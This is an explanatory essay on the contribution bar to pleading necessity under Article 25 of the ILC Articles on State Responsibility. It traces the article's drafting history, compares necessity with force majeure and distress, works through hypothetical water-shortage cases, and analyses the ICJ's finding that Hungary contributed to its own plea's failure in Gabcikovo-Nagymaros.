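# Self-created emergencies and the contribution bar on pleading necessity in international law

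## What is the plea of necessity, and what does the contribution bar add?

The plea of necessity is a defence in international law. A state that raises it concedes that its conduct conflicted with an international obligation, but argues that breaking the obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Under the contribution bar, a state may not plead necessity if it contributed to the situation of necessity, meaning the conflict between protecting the endangered interest and complying with the obligation.

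Both rules appear in Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission (ILC, 2007) adopted in 2001 and explained in a commentary. The ILC is the UN body of jurists that drafts and clarifies rules of international law.

### State responsibility and its defences

States take on obligations through treaties, through custom (unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as law) and sometimes through unilateral promises. A state that breaks an obligation must stop any ongoing wrongful conduct and make full reparation for the injury. Lawyers call the rules that create obligations "primary" and the rules about what follows a breach "secondary". The law professor Robert Sloane explains in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (2012) that necessity under Article 25 is a secondary rule. A state can therefore raise it against obligations on almost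 any subject, from debts to fisheries.

The Articles contain six general defences, under the heading "circumstances precluding wrongfulness":

- consent by the other state
- self-defence
- countermeasures, which answer an earlier wrong by the other state
- force majeure, where an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes compliance impossible
- distress, where an official such as a ship's captain breaks a rule to save lives in his or her care
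- necessity

None of them can excuse breaching a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which no state may depart, such as the bans on genocide and torture.

The International Law Commission describes a circumstance precluding wrongfulness as "a shield rather than a sword". It protects a state against a claim for breach but leaves the obligation in place. In *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that even a justified plea of necessity does not end a treaty. The treaty may lie dormant during the emergency, but the duty to perform it revives afterwards.

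Necessity is the most awkward of the six circumstances precluding wrongfulness, because the state that suffers the breach may have done nothing to bring it on. Consent, self-defence and countermeasures all depend on something the other state did first, and in force majeure the breaching state had no choice. A state that pleads necessity chose to protect its own interest, or sometimes a wider one, at the other state's expense.

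Governments have also abused the idea. When Germany occupied Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, its chancellor told the Reichstag that necessity knows no law. Other uses look far more reasonable. In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began to spill oil. After other remedies failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no legal justification beyond the extreme danger, and no state protested. The ILC wanted a rule that could excuse actions like Britain's but not ones like Germany's, so it worded Article 25 in the negative, saying that necessity "may not be invoked" unless a state meets the conditions.

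### The conditions in Article 25

Under paragraph 1, a state must satisfy four conditions:

1. **Essential interest.** The state must be protecting something of fundamental importance to itself, its people or the international community.
2. **Grave and imminent peril.** Evidence must show that a serious danger to that interest is close at hand or certain to arrive.
3. **Only way.** The state must have had no lawful alternative, even a more expensive or less convenient one.
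4. **No serious impairment.** The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states on the other side of the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.

Paragraph 2 then takes the plea away in two situations:

1. **Excluded obligations.** A state cannot plead necessity against an obligation that rules the plea out, expressly or by implication.
2. **Contribution.** A state cannot plead necessity if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

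The first condition is fairly easy to meet. The ILC declined to fix a list of essential interests because what counts as essential depends on the circumstances, and states have relied on interests well short of national survival. In 1893 Russia banned sealing in an area of the high seas because it feared that uncontrolled hunting would wipe out a seal population. The International Court of Justice had "no difficulty" in accepting that Hungary's concern for its natural environment related to an essential interest.

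In the Court's view, fear of a possible danger is not enough to establish a peril, however serious the uncertainty behind it. A distant danger can count as imminent if, at the time of the breach, its arrival was already certain and inevitable. The ILC accepts some uncertainty about the future, as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Experts will often disagree about fish stocks or the safety of a dam, and a state that waits for full agreement may wait too long.

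A 1912 arbitration shows how high the threshold of gravity can be. The Ottoman Empire blamed its late payment of a debt to Russia on extreme financial difficulties. The tribunal accepted that such an argument could succeed in principle but rejected it on the facts, because paying or borrowing some 6 million francs would hardly have put the empire's existence at risk.

A state fails the "only way" condition if it could have solved the problem another way, whether alone, with other states or through an international organisation. It also may do no more than the emergency strictly requires. Under the condition on impairment, a tribunal must weigh the other side's interests on a reasonable assessment, not merely from the standpoint of the state that broke the rule.

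The clearest examples of obligations that exclude the plea come from the law of armed conflict. Some humanitarian conventions expressly exclude military necessity. Others do so by implication, because their drafters meant them to apply in the very crises that a government would otherwise cite as its excuse.

These conditions are cumulative, so a state that fails any one of them cannot rely on necessity. The International Court of Justice held that the state concerned "is not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions, so a government cannot settle the matter by declaring that it faced an emergency.

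### What "in any case" does

The International Law Commission explains that the opening words of paragraph 2, "in any case", make its two exclusions general limits that apply in addition to the conditions in paragraph 1. A state may therefore prove an essential interest, a grave and imminent peril, the lack of any alternative and tolerable harm to others, and still lose because it contributed to the situation. Its contribution is not weighed against other factors at this stage, so a graver peril or a smaller injury to the other state does not make the plea available again.

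The contribution bar changes the outcome only where a state satisfies paragraph 1 in full, meaning that the danger was real and the breach was the only way to meet it. If the state fails any condition in that paragraph, its plea fails anyway. In Hungary's case, the Court rejected the plea on other grounds and added that Hungary's contribution would have defeated it even if the state of necessity had existed.

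Suppose that two states, Upland and Lowland, share a river, and a treaty obliges Upland to release a fixed volume of water to Lowland every week. A landslide buries the wells that supply Upland's capital, a city of two million people with nine days of stored water. Tankers can bring in a tenth of what the city needs, no neighbour has a pipeline, and Lowland refuses to let Upland pause the releases. Upland holds the water back for three weeks while it digs out the wells, then resumes the releases. Lowland's farmers lose part of a hay crop, but its towns have their own groundwater. Nothing in the treaty excludes a plea of necessity.

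On these facts Upland has a good defence. It protected an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, it had no other way to do so, and it did not seriously damage any essential interest of Lowland's. Its duty to release the water resumed when the wells were working again.

In a second version of the case, only the cause of the landslide is different. Upland's mining ministry had piled quarry waste on the slope above the wells for ten years, and the waste heap came down. The city still has nine days of water, the tankers still carry a tenth of what it needs, and Lowland still loses some hay. If a tribunal finds that the heap contributed substantially to the emergency, Upland loses the plea altogether, even though its government had the same options on the day of the decision as in the first version.

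The people of the capital get their water in both versions, but Upland's legal position differs. In the first version, Upland would owe Lowland at most compensation for its material loss, and the Articles leave open whether it owes even that. In the second, Upland has committed an internationally wrongful act and owes Lowland full reparation.

### Who decides

The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, can hear a dispute between states only if they have consented to its jurisdiction. Hungary and Slovakia consented in a special agreement signed in 1993. Without consent, the Court may never rule on a plea of necessity. When Canada seized a Spanish fishing vessel, the *Estai*, on the high seas, it said it had to act urgently to save threatened fish stocks. Spain sued, and the Court held in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction.

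States can also set up an arbitral tribunal for a single dispute. New Zealand and France did so in the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration, after France removed two French officers from confinement on a Pacific island. In 1990 the tribunal expressed doubt that international law recognised a defence of necessity at all.

Much of the recent case law comes from investment tribunals. These panels, usually of three arbitrators, hear foreign investors' claims against the state in which they invested, typically under a treaty between that state and the investor's home state. Almost all of the investment decisions on necessity that Sloane discusses arose from Argentina's fiscal crisis at the turn of the century. In many investment cases, the losing side can apply to an annulment committee, a three-member panel that can set aside an award on narrow grounds but does not retry the case. Investment tribunals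 do not have to follow one another's readings of Article 25, so two panels can hear much the same evidence and reach opposite results.

### The standing of the Articles

All these bodies work from the Articles, which are not a treaty and which no state has ratified. Sloane writes that the ILC did not ask for an immediate convention because some of the articles were controversial and seemed unlikely to attract enough agreement. A later United Nations report recounts that in December 2001 the General Assembly took note of the Articles and commended them to governments "without prejudice to the question of their future adoption".

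Governments debated that question again in October and November 2025, according to the United Nations' summary of the proceedings, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*. Several wanted to negotiate a convention, while others feared that negotiations would upset a balance that courts already accept. The General Assembly will return to the matter in 2028.

Courts refer to the Articles even though these have not become a treaty. The United Nations' *Materials on the responsibility of states for internationally wrongful acts* (2023) records 453 instances, up to January 2022, in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the Articles, their earlier drafts or the commentaries. A further United Nations compilation adds 88 cases from the following three years. These figures cover the Articles as a whole, so they are evidence of the text's general authority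 but not of agreement about necessity in particular.

The rule on necessity binds states as custom, which applies without a treaty. In 1997 the International Court of Justice applied draft Article 33, the ILC's 1980 version of the rule, and held that its conditions, including non-contribution, "reflect customary international law". Investment tribunals have generally assumed the same of Article 25.

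Sloane finds the reasoning behind this circular. The Court cited no authority except the ILC's draft. It did not apply its usual method for identifying custom, which is to examine what states do and what they believe the law requires. Four years later the ILC relied on the Court's statement to support Article 25, and in 2004 the Court treated Article 25 as custom, again without analysis.

The criticism has force, but two points count against it. Hungary and Slovakia had both accepted draft Article 33 as the right test, so neither gave the Court a reason to question it. The International Law Commission also collected incidents going back to 1832 in which, by its own description, states and tribunals had accepted the plea in principle "or at least not rejected" it. But those incidents support the existence of the defence, while the only authority the Commission cites for the contribution bar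 in the relevant paragraph of its commentary is the Court's judgment against Hungary. The bar therefore has less support in custom than the plea does, though a state that argued this today would still have the Court's own words against it.

The commentary has less authority than the Articles. It is the drafters' explanation of their text, and the General Assembly annexed only the Articles to its 2001 resolution. Tribunals treat the commentary as persuasive guidance. Its lesser standing matters for the contribution bar because Article 25 uses the word "contributed" without qualification, and the requirement that the contribution be substantial appears only in the commentary.

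## How much must a state contribute, and to what?

Article 25(2)(b) does not specify how large a state's contribution must be to bar it from pleading necessity. It also leaves some doubt about whether the state must have contributed to the danger itself or to the wider situation in which it could escape the danger only by breaking an obligation. The drafting history explains where the wording came from but does not fully settle either question.

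### How "contributed" entered the rule

A special rapporteur of the ILC is a member who studies a topic and proposes draft articles for the others to debate. In 1980 the rapporteur on necessity, the Italian jurist Roberto Ago, took the view that the peril must be entirely beyond the control of the state pleading necessity. The article he proposed was milder, barring the plea only where the state had "caused" the situation.

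Several members wanted a stricter verb than "caused by". The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1618th meeting* (1980) shows Christopher Pinto, who chaired the session, asking for "contributed to" instead. At the end of the previous meeting, another member had pointed out that the draft articles on force majeure and distress already spoke of a state that "has contributed", and that the same words here would cover a state that failed to take steps to prevent the situation. Senjin Tsuruoka of Japan also wanted the three articles to match.

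Ago left the choice to the drafting committee. He accepted that "contribute" had the advantage of consistency but warned that it might make the provision "somewhat strict". His example was a state that had pursued "too lax a financial policy" and so contributed to a crisis it had not really caused. He asked whether it was fair to deny that state any excuse if the danger to it was extreme. Tribunals faced a very similar situation after Argentina's 2001 crisis.

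The International Law Commission (1980) chose the stricter verb in the provisional text it adopted that summer. Draft Article 33(2)(c) denied the plea to a state that had contributed to "the occurrence of the state of necessity".

Governments were divided when they discussed the draft in the General Assembly's legal committee that November. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, lists Brazil, Finland and Italy among the supporters of the condition. West Germany, Israel, Argentina, the United States and Tunisia were more doubtful. The West German delegate imagined a state that fails to put enough lights or warnings on a recently discovered reef. A tanker runs aground there and its oil threatens the coast. The delegate thought it would be unfair to forbid that state to bomb the wreck, unless the state had caused the disaster deliberately or by fraud. Yet one ILC member had wanted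 the new verb to cover just this sort of failure to prevent an emergency.

By 1999 James Crawford was the special rapporteur, and under his proposals the articles would no longer match. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2587th meeting* (1999), he considered the exclusion for force majeure "unduly broad". He explained that states often contribute to an impossibility as one link in a chain of events, without necessarily acting unlawfully. He proposed a narrower exclusion based on Article 61 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a party cannot rely on an impossibility that results from its own breach. He also added an exclusion for a state that had voluntarily assumed the risk.

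Crawford left the necessity article almost untouched, partly because the International Court of Justice had endorsed the draft two years earlier. He identified two problems with the article, armed humanitarian intervention and scientific uncertainty, but did not include contribution.

The word "contributed" was added to the necessity article partly to match the neighbouring articles, and it stayed after those articles had changed. The final 2001 text replaced "the occurrence of the state of necessity" with "the situation of necessity" but kept "contributed".

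### The same question in force majeure and distress

| Defence | Provisional text, 1979–80 | Final text, 2001 | Threshold in the commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force majeure (Article 23) | The state "has contributed" | The situation is "due" to the state's conduct, alone or combined with other factors; or the state assumed the risk | The state's role must be "substantial" |
| Distress (Article 24) | The state "has contributed" | The situation is "due" to the state's conduct, alone or combined with other factors | Same formula as force majeure |
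| Necessity (Article 25) | The state "has contributed" | The state "has contributed" | "Sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral" |

The International Law Commission explains in its commentary on force majeure that merely contributing to the impossibility does not defeat the plea. A state that unknowingly helped to cause it, through something it might, in hindsight, have done differently, keeps the defence if it acted in good faith and did not make the event any less unforeseen. For example, a government that must deliver medicines might store them in a warehouse that an unprecedented earthquake then destroys. Its choice of warehouse contributed to the loss, but nobody would call the loss "due" to that choice. By contrast, when Burundi pleaded force majeure against a Libyan investment company, the tribunal rejected the plea because the supposed impossibility resulted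 from Burundi's own unilateral decision.

Another reason for the ILC's leniency in cases of distress is that saving life comes first. The ILC accepts that a state pleading distress will often have contributed to the danger, at least indirectly. For example, a naval captain who sails on a doubtful forecast and then runs for shelter in foreign waters has helped to put the crew at risk. If every contribution of this kind defeated the plea, captains would have a reason to stay out in the storm.

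The explanation for necessity is much shorter. Paragraph 20 of the commentary on Article 25 restates the bar, gives Hungary as the example and sets the threshold at a "sufficiently substantial" contribution. It adds that the wording is more categorical than in Articles 23 and 24 "because necessity needs to be more narrowly confined".

Past abuses and the burden on states that did nothing wrong are understandable reasons for the ILC to keep necessity rare in general. They don't explain why a tribunal should be stricter about the state's own part in the emergency in particular, or how much stricter it should be. The drafting history also casts some doubt on the ILC's explanation. In 1980 the ILC chose "contributed" for all three defences, and the contrast appeared only when it relaxed the other two.

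Only the article on force majeure mentions assumption of risk, which means accepting in advance that a danger may materialise. The acceptance must be unequivocal and directed towards those to whom the state owes the obligation. Article 25 has no equivalent, and its closest provision is paragraph 2(a), which applies if the obligation itself rules out the plea. A state that knowingly took a risk, but did nothing to bring on the danger or remove its other options, has not obviously "contributed" to the situation of necessity.

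### Two thresholds that are hard to tell apart

The three articles seem to imply that a state should lose necessity more easily than force majeure or distress, because having "contributed" to a situation is less than having the situation be "due" to one's conduct. The commentary blurs this difference. Under the commentary, a state loses force majeure if its role was "substantial", and necessity if its contribution was "sufficiently substantial". Read alone, those two phrases suggest the same test, or perhaps even a more lenient one for necessity.

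One way to distinguish the two tests is to read "due" as referring to the main cause. A state could then lose the plea of necessity by being one significant cause among several, but would lose force majeure only by being the main one. This reading fits the ILC's remark that a contribution is not enough to bar force majeure. It fits less well with the text of Article 23, under which the bar applies even if the state's conduct worked "in combination with other factors" and does not require that conduct to outweigh them.

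Another way to give effect to the stricter wording is to look at the kind of conduct instead of its size. The ILC expressly excuses good-faith, unwitting contributions to force majeure, but its commentary on necessity contains no such allowance. A state that innocently contributed to its own troubles could therefore keep a defence of force majeure but lose one of necessity, even if its contribution was equally large in both cases. But the silence of the necessity commentary is weak evidence for this reading, and whether a state must have been at fault is itself disputed.

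Manton objects that "sufficiently substantial" begs the question, since a tribunal still has to decide what is sufficient. The tribunal in *Suez*, one of the Argentine investment cases, stressed that the operative word was "contribute", not "cause" or "create". It was right that contributing requires less than causing or creating, so a state cannot escape the bar by arguing that others also played a part. But this does not settle how large the state's contribution must be.

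It is reasonably clear that a trivial or remote contribution does not trigger the bar, and that a state can trigger it without being the only cause of its emergency, or probably even the main one. Most cases likely to be litigated fall between those points, and for these the ILC required a "substantial" contribution without explaining how to measure it.

### Contributing to the peril or to the conflict

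Article 25 refers to a "grave and imminent peril" in paragraph 1 but to "the situation of necessity" in paragraph 2(b). The International Law Commission writes in its commentary that necessity arises where there is an "irreconcilable conflict" between an essential interest and an obligation. On that account, a situation of necessity requires a peril, but it also requires an obligation that conflicts with dealing with the peril and the absence of any lawful alternative.

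A state can therefore add to the conflict without adding to the danger. In another version of the Upland example, the landslide that buried the capital's wells and led Upland to hold back river water from Lowland was entirely natural. But a year earlier, Upland's government had torn up a pipeline from a lake in a third country because it was expensive to maintain. With the pipeline, the capital would have had enough water while engineers dug out the wells, and Lowland would have received all its water.

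Upland keeps its plea if the bar concerns only the peril, since tearing up a pipeline does not make hillsides collapse. But it would probably lose the plea if the bar concerns the conflict, because it removed the one lawful alternative to breaking the treaty, and a tribunal could hardly call that incidental.

The wording favours reading paragraph 2(b) as referring to the conflict rather than the peril, because the drafters had used "peril" a few lines earlier and chose a different phrase here. The way the article works is also an argument for this reading. The "only way" condition does not bar Upland's plea, because a pipeline that no longer exists is not an available alternative. Unless paragraph 2(b) covers the decision to remove the pipeline, a state could destroy its own alternatives and then truthfully plead that it had none.

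This reading should be limited to what the state did to bring on the danger or to remove other ways of averting it, with the obligation taken as given. Otherwise, because the obligation is also part of the conflict, any state could be said to contribute to the conflict by signing the treaty it later breaks. That would abolish the plea for treaty obligations, and nobody suggests that the ILC meant to do so.

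The drafting record gives the textual argument only modest support. When Ago raised his example of lax financial policy, he described a "situation" that was "fraught with extreme danger", as if the situation and the danger were much the same. Manton also quotes him on the state that intentionally creates "a situation of danger" in order to evade a duty. He seems to have had mainly the danger in mind. Sloane endorses a more general caution from the law professor David Caron, that decision-makers should treat the Articles as evidence of the law and not apply them word for word as if they were a treaty. That caution weighs against a tribunal relying entirely on the use of "situation" rather than "peril".

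Still, the reading based on the conflict is better. It gives the words their ordinary meaning, agrees with the ILC's account of necessity, and closes an obvious loophole. In many disputes the choice of reading will make no difference, because a state that helps to create the danger usually helps to create the conflict too. The choice matters when a state has spent its reserves or let its alternatives lapse before an external danger arose.

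### A city five units short

A city needs 100 units of water for the season. Its rivers normally supply all 100, and the state keeps a reserve of 30 for bad years. The state sells 15 units of the reserve, and a drought then cuts the inflow to 80. That leaves the city with 95 units, 80 from the rivers and 15 from the reserve. To cover the gap, the state withholds 5 units that a treaty obliges it to release to its neighbour. In this example, a shortage of 5 units would have shut the hospitals, no other supply was available, the neighbour suffered little, and the treaty does not exclude a plea of necessity.

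Neither event would have caused a shortage by itself. The drought alone would have left the city with 80 + 30 = 110 units, and the sale alone would have left it with 100 + 15 = 115.

If **any causal link** is enough, the state loses, because its sale of the water was a "but for" cause of the shortage and the breach. This test is too broad, however. Suppose the government had encouraged new housing some years earlier, and this had raised the city's needs from 90 units to 100. The 95 units available would have met the old need, so the housing policy is also a "but for" cause. The test is inconsistent with the ILC's threshold, which excludes contributions that are merely incidental or peripheral.

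If the contribution must be substantial, the state probably loses, though the point is arguable. The neighbour will argue that the state sold half of a reserve that existed solely to carry the city through a drought, and that the full reserve would have left the city with 10 units to spare. The state will reply that the drought took more water than the sale did, and that the remaining reserve would have covered a fall in inflow of up to 15 units. Both sides have their facts right, but the neighbour has the stronger argument because the sale turned a drought the city could have managed into an emergency, which is difficult to describe as a peripheral contribution.

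**"Due to" the state's conduct.** Articles 23 and 24 would apply this test if the state were pleading force majeure or distress. (It could not plead force majeure on these facts, because releasing the 5 units was dangerous but possible.) Read literally, the test defeats the state, because the shortage was due to the sale in combination with another factor, the drought. But the ILC also says that contributing is not enough. If "due" means that the state's conduct must be the main cause, the state can point to the drought and may well keep its defence. It can also argue that it sold the water in good faith and that the sale made the drought no less unforeseen. This test ought to be the most lenient of the three, but its result depends on which part of the commentary a tribunal stresses.

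It is tempting to settle the matter by working out how much of the shortage the state caused. The arithmetic is easy to do, and it gives a different result for each way of doing it:

| Method | Drought's share | Sale's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the water lost to each (20 and 15 units) | 57% | 43% |
| Ask how much of the shortage would vanish without each | 100% | 100% |
| Add the events in the order they happened, sale first | 100% | 0% |
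| Add them in the reverse order, drought first | 0% | 100% |
| Average the two orders | 50% | 50% |

None of these contains a mistake. In a normal year the city has 130 units and needs 100, so it can lose 30 without harm. The drought and the sale together took 35, which left the city 5 units short, and that shortage cannot be attributed to one event more than to the other. A tribunal must choose a method for dividing it between them, and Article 25 does not favour any particular method.

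Even an agreed percentage for a state's contribution would not decide whether it can plead necessity, because the contribution bar is all or nothing and the ILC named no figure at which a state loses the plea. Percentages are more useful elsewhere in the Articles, where a tribunal setting reparation takes into account an injured state's contribution to its own injury. There, a share of 43 per cent could reduce the payment.

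Suppose a harsher drought cuts the inflow to 60 units instead of 80. With the full reserve, the city would have had 90 units, 10 short of what it needs. After the sale it has 75 and is 25 short. The sale made the shortage two and a half times as large, but there would have been an emergency without it. The state can argue that it did not bring about the situation of necessity, because it would have had to withhold water from its neighbour anyway, while the neighbour can reply that the state caused 15 of the 25 missing units. Dividing responsibility might excuse the state for the first 10 units and hold it responsible for the other 15, but Article 25(2)(b), as written, does not provide for this.

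In the example, whether the state contributed also depends on how a tribunal describes the peril. The state did nothing to bring on the drought, but the sale was one of two causes of the shortage of drinking water. A tribunal that looks at the whole conflict does not have to choose between these descriptions, because the sale used up the water that would have let the state keep its promise.

A tribunal still has to judge the sale itself, and it cannot do so from the quantities. The state may have sold the water in a wet year to help a neighbour whose wells had failed, or for cash a week after its meteorologists forecast the drought. The city is 5 units short either way, and a tribunal cannot tell from the wording of Article 25 whether it may treat the two sales differently.

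## Did Hungary help to create the ecological emergency it pleaded?

The International Court of Justice found in 1997 that Hungary had helped to create the emergency, and the ILC later used Hungary as its example of a state whose plea fails because of the contribution bar. But the Court dealt with the point in a single numbered paragraph and did not identify the act or omission by which Hungary had contributed. The facts in that paragraph are good evidence that Hungary accepted a risk, but much weaker evidence that it caused a danger.

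### The dams and the changes of plan

In September 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia, then both communist states, signed a treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. They wanted electricity, easier navigation and protection from floods, and they agreed to share the costs and the power equally. The main power station would stand at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia, on a canal that diverted water from the old riverbed. A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would create the reservoir that fed the canal. Hungary would build another dam, with a smaller power station, at Nagymaros, more than 100 kilometres downstream.

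Under the plans, Gabčíkovo would run mainly in "peak mode", storing water and releasing it when demand for electricity was highest. The dam at Nagymaros would even out the surges. The two governments never settled the final operating rules, although much of the danger depended on those rules.

Hungary came to fear for Budapest's drinking water and for the Szigetköz, a wetland of side channels next to the old riverbed. About two-thirds of the capital's water came from wells on an island downstream of Nagymaros, which drew in river water through gravel that filtered it. Hungary argued that the dam would erode the riverbed there, so the wells would yield less and dirtier water. In the Szigetköz, it expected the diversion to lower the groundwater, cut off the side channels and kill much of the wildlife.

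Both sides changed the timetable twice before Hungary stopped work:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1978 | Work begins, with completion due in 1991 |
| 10 October 1983 | At Hungary's request, the two states postpone the works by four years |
| 6 February 1989 | Again at Hungary's request, they bring the works forward by 15 months, with the whole system to run in 1994 |
| 13 May 1989 | Hungary suspends work at Nagymaros |
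| 21 July 1989 | Hungary extends the suspension and also stops work at Dunakiliti |
| 27 October 1989 | Hungary abandons Nagymaros and leaves Dunakiliti suspended |
| 19 May 1992 | Hungary gives notice that it is ending the treaty |

By spring 1989 the Dunakiliti dam was 90 per cent complete and the Gabčíkovo dam 85 per cent. At Nagymaros, Hungary had built dykes and a temporary enclosure for the construction site, but had not started on the dam itself.

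In June 1989 the Hungarian government passed on the view of a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences that building to the original plan carried an unacceptable risk. The committee also said it did not know enough about the consequences and could not state that harm was certain. That October, Czechoslovakia offered to negotiate limits on peak operation, or even to rule it out, and to give back the 15 months so that Hungary could study the ecological problems. In return, it wanted Hungary to start preparing at once to close the river at Dunakiliti. Hungary refused to dam the river there until the two states agreed on environmental guarantees.

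### Paragraph 57, step by step

The Court had rejected Hungary's plea before it considered whether Hungary had contributed to the emergency. It found that the dangers were mostly long-term and uncertain, so they were not imminent in 1989. It also found that Hungary had other ways of dealing with them. Hungary could have dumped gravel in the river below Nagymaros to replace what the current carried off, or purified river water for Budapest, though either would have cost more. Hungary could also have regulated some of the flow into the Szigetköz, because the Dunakiliti dam stood on its territory. Negotiations that might have changed the project were still under way.

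The rest of paragraph 57 deals with Hungary's own part in the situation:

1. Hungary decided to conclude the 1977 treaty and treated it as valid until May 1992, whatever the political circumstances in which it had signed.
2. Both states had already carried out "a great many" scientific and technical studies.
3. Hungary was therefore "presumably aware of the situation as then known" when it took on its obligations.
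4. Hungary replied that the studies had been inadequate and that a full assessment was impossible at the time. The Court answered that the two states had nonetheless thought about the environment, since Articles 15, 19 and 20 of the treaty dealt with water quality, nature and fishing.
5. In 1983 Hungary asked for slower work, mainly for economic reasons but partly for ecological ones.
6. In 1989, when by its own account scientific knowledge had advanced significantly, Hungary asked for faster work and then suspended it three months later.
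7. From "all these elements" the Court inferred that Hungary could not have relied on a state of necessity even if one had existed, because it "had helped, by act or omission to bring it about".

The first six steps concern what Hungary knew, agreed to and asked for, and the paragraph does not explain how they support the seventh, which is a conclusion about what Hungary brought about. The Court did not say how any of Hungary's decisions had made the wells or the wetland less safe.

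The Court also did not consider how large Hungary's contribution was. Four years later, the International Law Commission added a requirement that the contribution be substantial, but did not say whether Hungary's would have met it.

The finding on contribution was also only an alternative ground, which makes it difficult to assess. It assumes that the peril was established and that Hungary had no other way to avert it, though the Court rejected both points. Whether Hungary contributed in that hypothetical case depends on details the Court had no reason to supply. If the danger was already clear in 1977, Hungary signed the treaty knowing of it, but what Hungary knew then matters much less if the danger became clear only in 1989.

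### Did Hungary cause a danger or accept a risk?

Suppose a state promises its neighbour to keep a mountain road open all winter, knowing the area is prone to avalanches. An avalanche buries a village, and the state closes the road because it needs every snowplough for the rescue. The state accepted the risk of such an emergency, but it did not cause the avalanche. If it had cleared the forest from the slope to build a ski run, it would have helped to cause the avalanche, whether or not it had thought about the risk.

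Hungary's decisions fall mostly on the side of accepting a risk.

Signing the treaty cannot by itself count as contributing to the emergency, because a state could then never plead necessity against a treaty obligation. A narrower rule that counted the signature only where the state knew of the danger would be more reasonable, but it would make the case depend on the state's knowledge, which does not make a dam more dangerous.

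Hungary postponed the danger by slowing the work in 1983. At most, one could criticise Hungary for failing to use the extra years to learn more about it.

Hungary's 1989 request to speed up the project is the most promising candidate for a harmful act, because it would have brought the danger 15 months closer. But Hungary stopped work three months later, before it had begun the dam that supposedly threatened Budapest's wells. The request is better evidence that Hungary did not believe in the peril than that it helped create it, since a government that thought its capital was about to lose its water would be unlikely to ask for faster construction. That weakens Hungary's case under the ordinary conditions for necessity, which it had already failed to meet.

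Slovakia, which took over Czechoslovakia's side of the dispute after that country split up in 1993, also used the speed-up to argue estoppel, a doctrine that stops a state from going back on a position that another state has relied on to its detriment. The hearing transcript of 14 April 1997, published by the International Court of Justice (1997), records Slovakia's counsel Alain Pellet arguing under that name that Hungary had induced its partner to make huge efforts and could not then simply withdraw. Hungary's changes of pace fit that argument well, but estoppel protects the partner's reliance whether or not Hungary caused any danger.

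Before 1980, dredging for building materials had deepened the riverbed near the wells. The Court noted this when it discussed the peril, and concluded that much of the damage Hungary feared had happened years earlier. This is the clearest example in the judgment of human activity in Hungary physically harming what Hungary wanted to protect, but the Court did not mention it when it discussed contribution. The facts were also in dispute. According to Slovakia's counsel, Hungary's experts told the judges during their visit to the river that the excessive dredging had nothing to do with the project, but Hungary then described it in court as part of the project.

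*The Hague duel* (The Slovak Spectator, 1997) reported that the judges voted 14 to 1 that Hungary had not been entitled to stop the works. Hungary's Géza Herczegh dissented on this point. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Herczegh* (1997), he was certain that the Nagymaros dam would erode the riverbed, as dams upstream in Austria had done near Bratislava, even if nobody could say exactly when the wells would suffer. He called the finding on contribution "surprising" because it implied that Hungary should have finished the dam, in which case Hungary alone would have caused the catastrophe.

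Herczegh pointed out that Hungary's case was unusual because the danger would have come from fulfilling the obligation itself. In most examples of necessity, a state breaks a promise to free up the means to deal with a danger from outside the obligation, such as a landslide or a drought. Hungary had promised to build the thing it feared, so every step towards keeping the promise would have increased the danger, and breaking it kept the danger from arising.

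His argument does not overcome the contribution bar. The bar concerns what a state did before the breach, and nobody claimed that Hungary contributed to the emergency by stopping work. Herczegh himself wrote that a state of necessity already existed "as a result of the start of the works". Hungary had taken part in those works for eleven years, so if starting them created the emergency, Hungary was one of the two states that created it.

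A better case for the Court's conclusion would focus on the conflict between Hungary's interest and its obligation, rather than on the danger alone. Stopping in 1978 would have cost Czechoslovakia little, but by 1989 it had nearly finished Gabčíkovo and stood to lose a vast investment. Hungary already had some ecological concerns in 1983, when the two states were rewriting the timetable anyway, but it asked for a delay instead of a safer design. By continuing with the project, it missed the chance to resolve the conflict at less expense. That would give some content to the word "omission", but the argument would also need evidence that Czechoslovakia would have agreed to a different design in 1983, a point the Court did not pursue.

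### Assumption of risk and Article 23(2)(b)

Article 23(2)(b) denies a defence of force majeure to a state that assumed the risk of the situation. Article 25 has no such clause, but the comparison is useful. The International Law Commission explains that a state can assume a risk in the terms of the obligation, by its conduct or by a unilateral act. It can do so, for example, by undertaking to prevent the situation. If Hungary had pleaded force majeure, Slovakia could have pointed to Article 15 of the 1977 treaty, in which both states promised to ensure that the project did not impair the quality of the Danube's water. On this view, Hungary had taken responsibility for the problem it later complained about.

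Hungary could have answered that promising to keep the water clean did not mean accepting the risk that it would be polluted. The clause is at least as good evidence that both states expected the project to stay within environmental limits. Since acceptance of a risk must be unequivocal, Hungary would have had the stronger argument. The Court's finding that Hungary was "presumably" aware of the situation falls well short of that standard. The evidence on which the Court found that Hungary had contributed to a state of necessity would therefore probably not have been enough to show an assumption of risk under Article 23.

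"Contributed" in Article 25 could be read to include accepting a risk. The ILC knew about the Hungarian judgment when it finished the Articles, and it may have thought that the word already covered such cases. But Article 23 has a separate clause on accepted risks, so the ILC evidently did not think that a rule about a state's conduct also covered the risks it had accepted. The more natural conclusion is that accepting a risk is not, by itself, a contribution.

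This need not let a state escape the consequences of an agreement it understood. A treaty might well exclude the plea, at least by implication, for a danger both sides had discussed and accepted. Slovakia's counsel Samuel Wordsworth argued along these lines at the hearing, saying that if the two states knew in 1977 what the project would do, the same effects could not create a state of necessity twelve years later. He cited draft Article 33(2)(b), on treaties that exclude the plea, rather than the contribution bar in paragraph 2(c).

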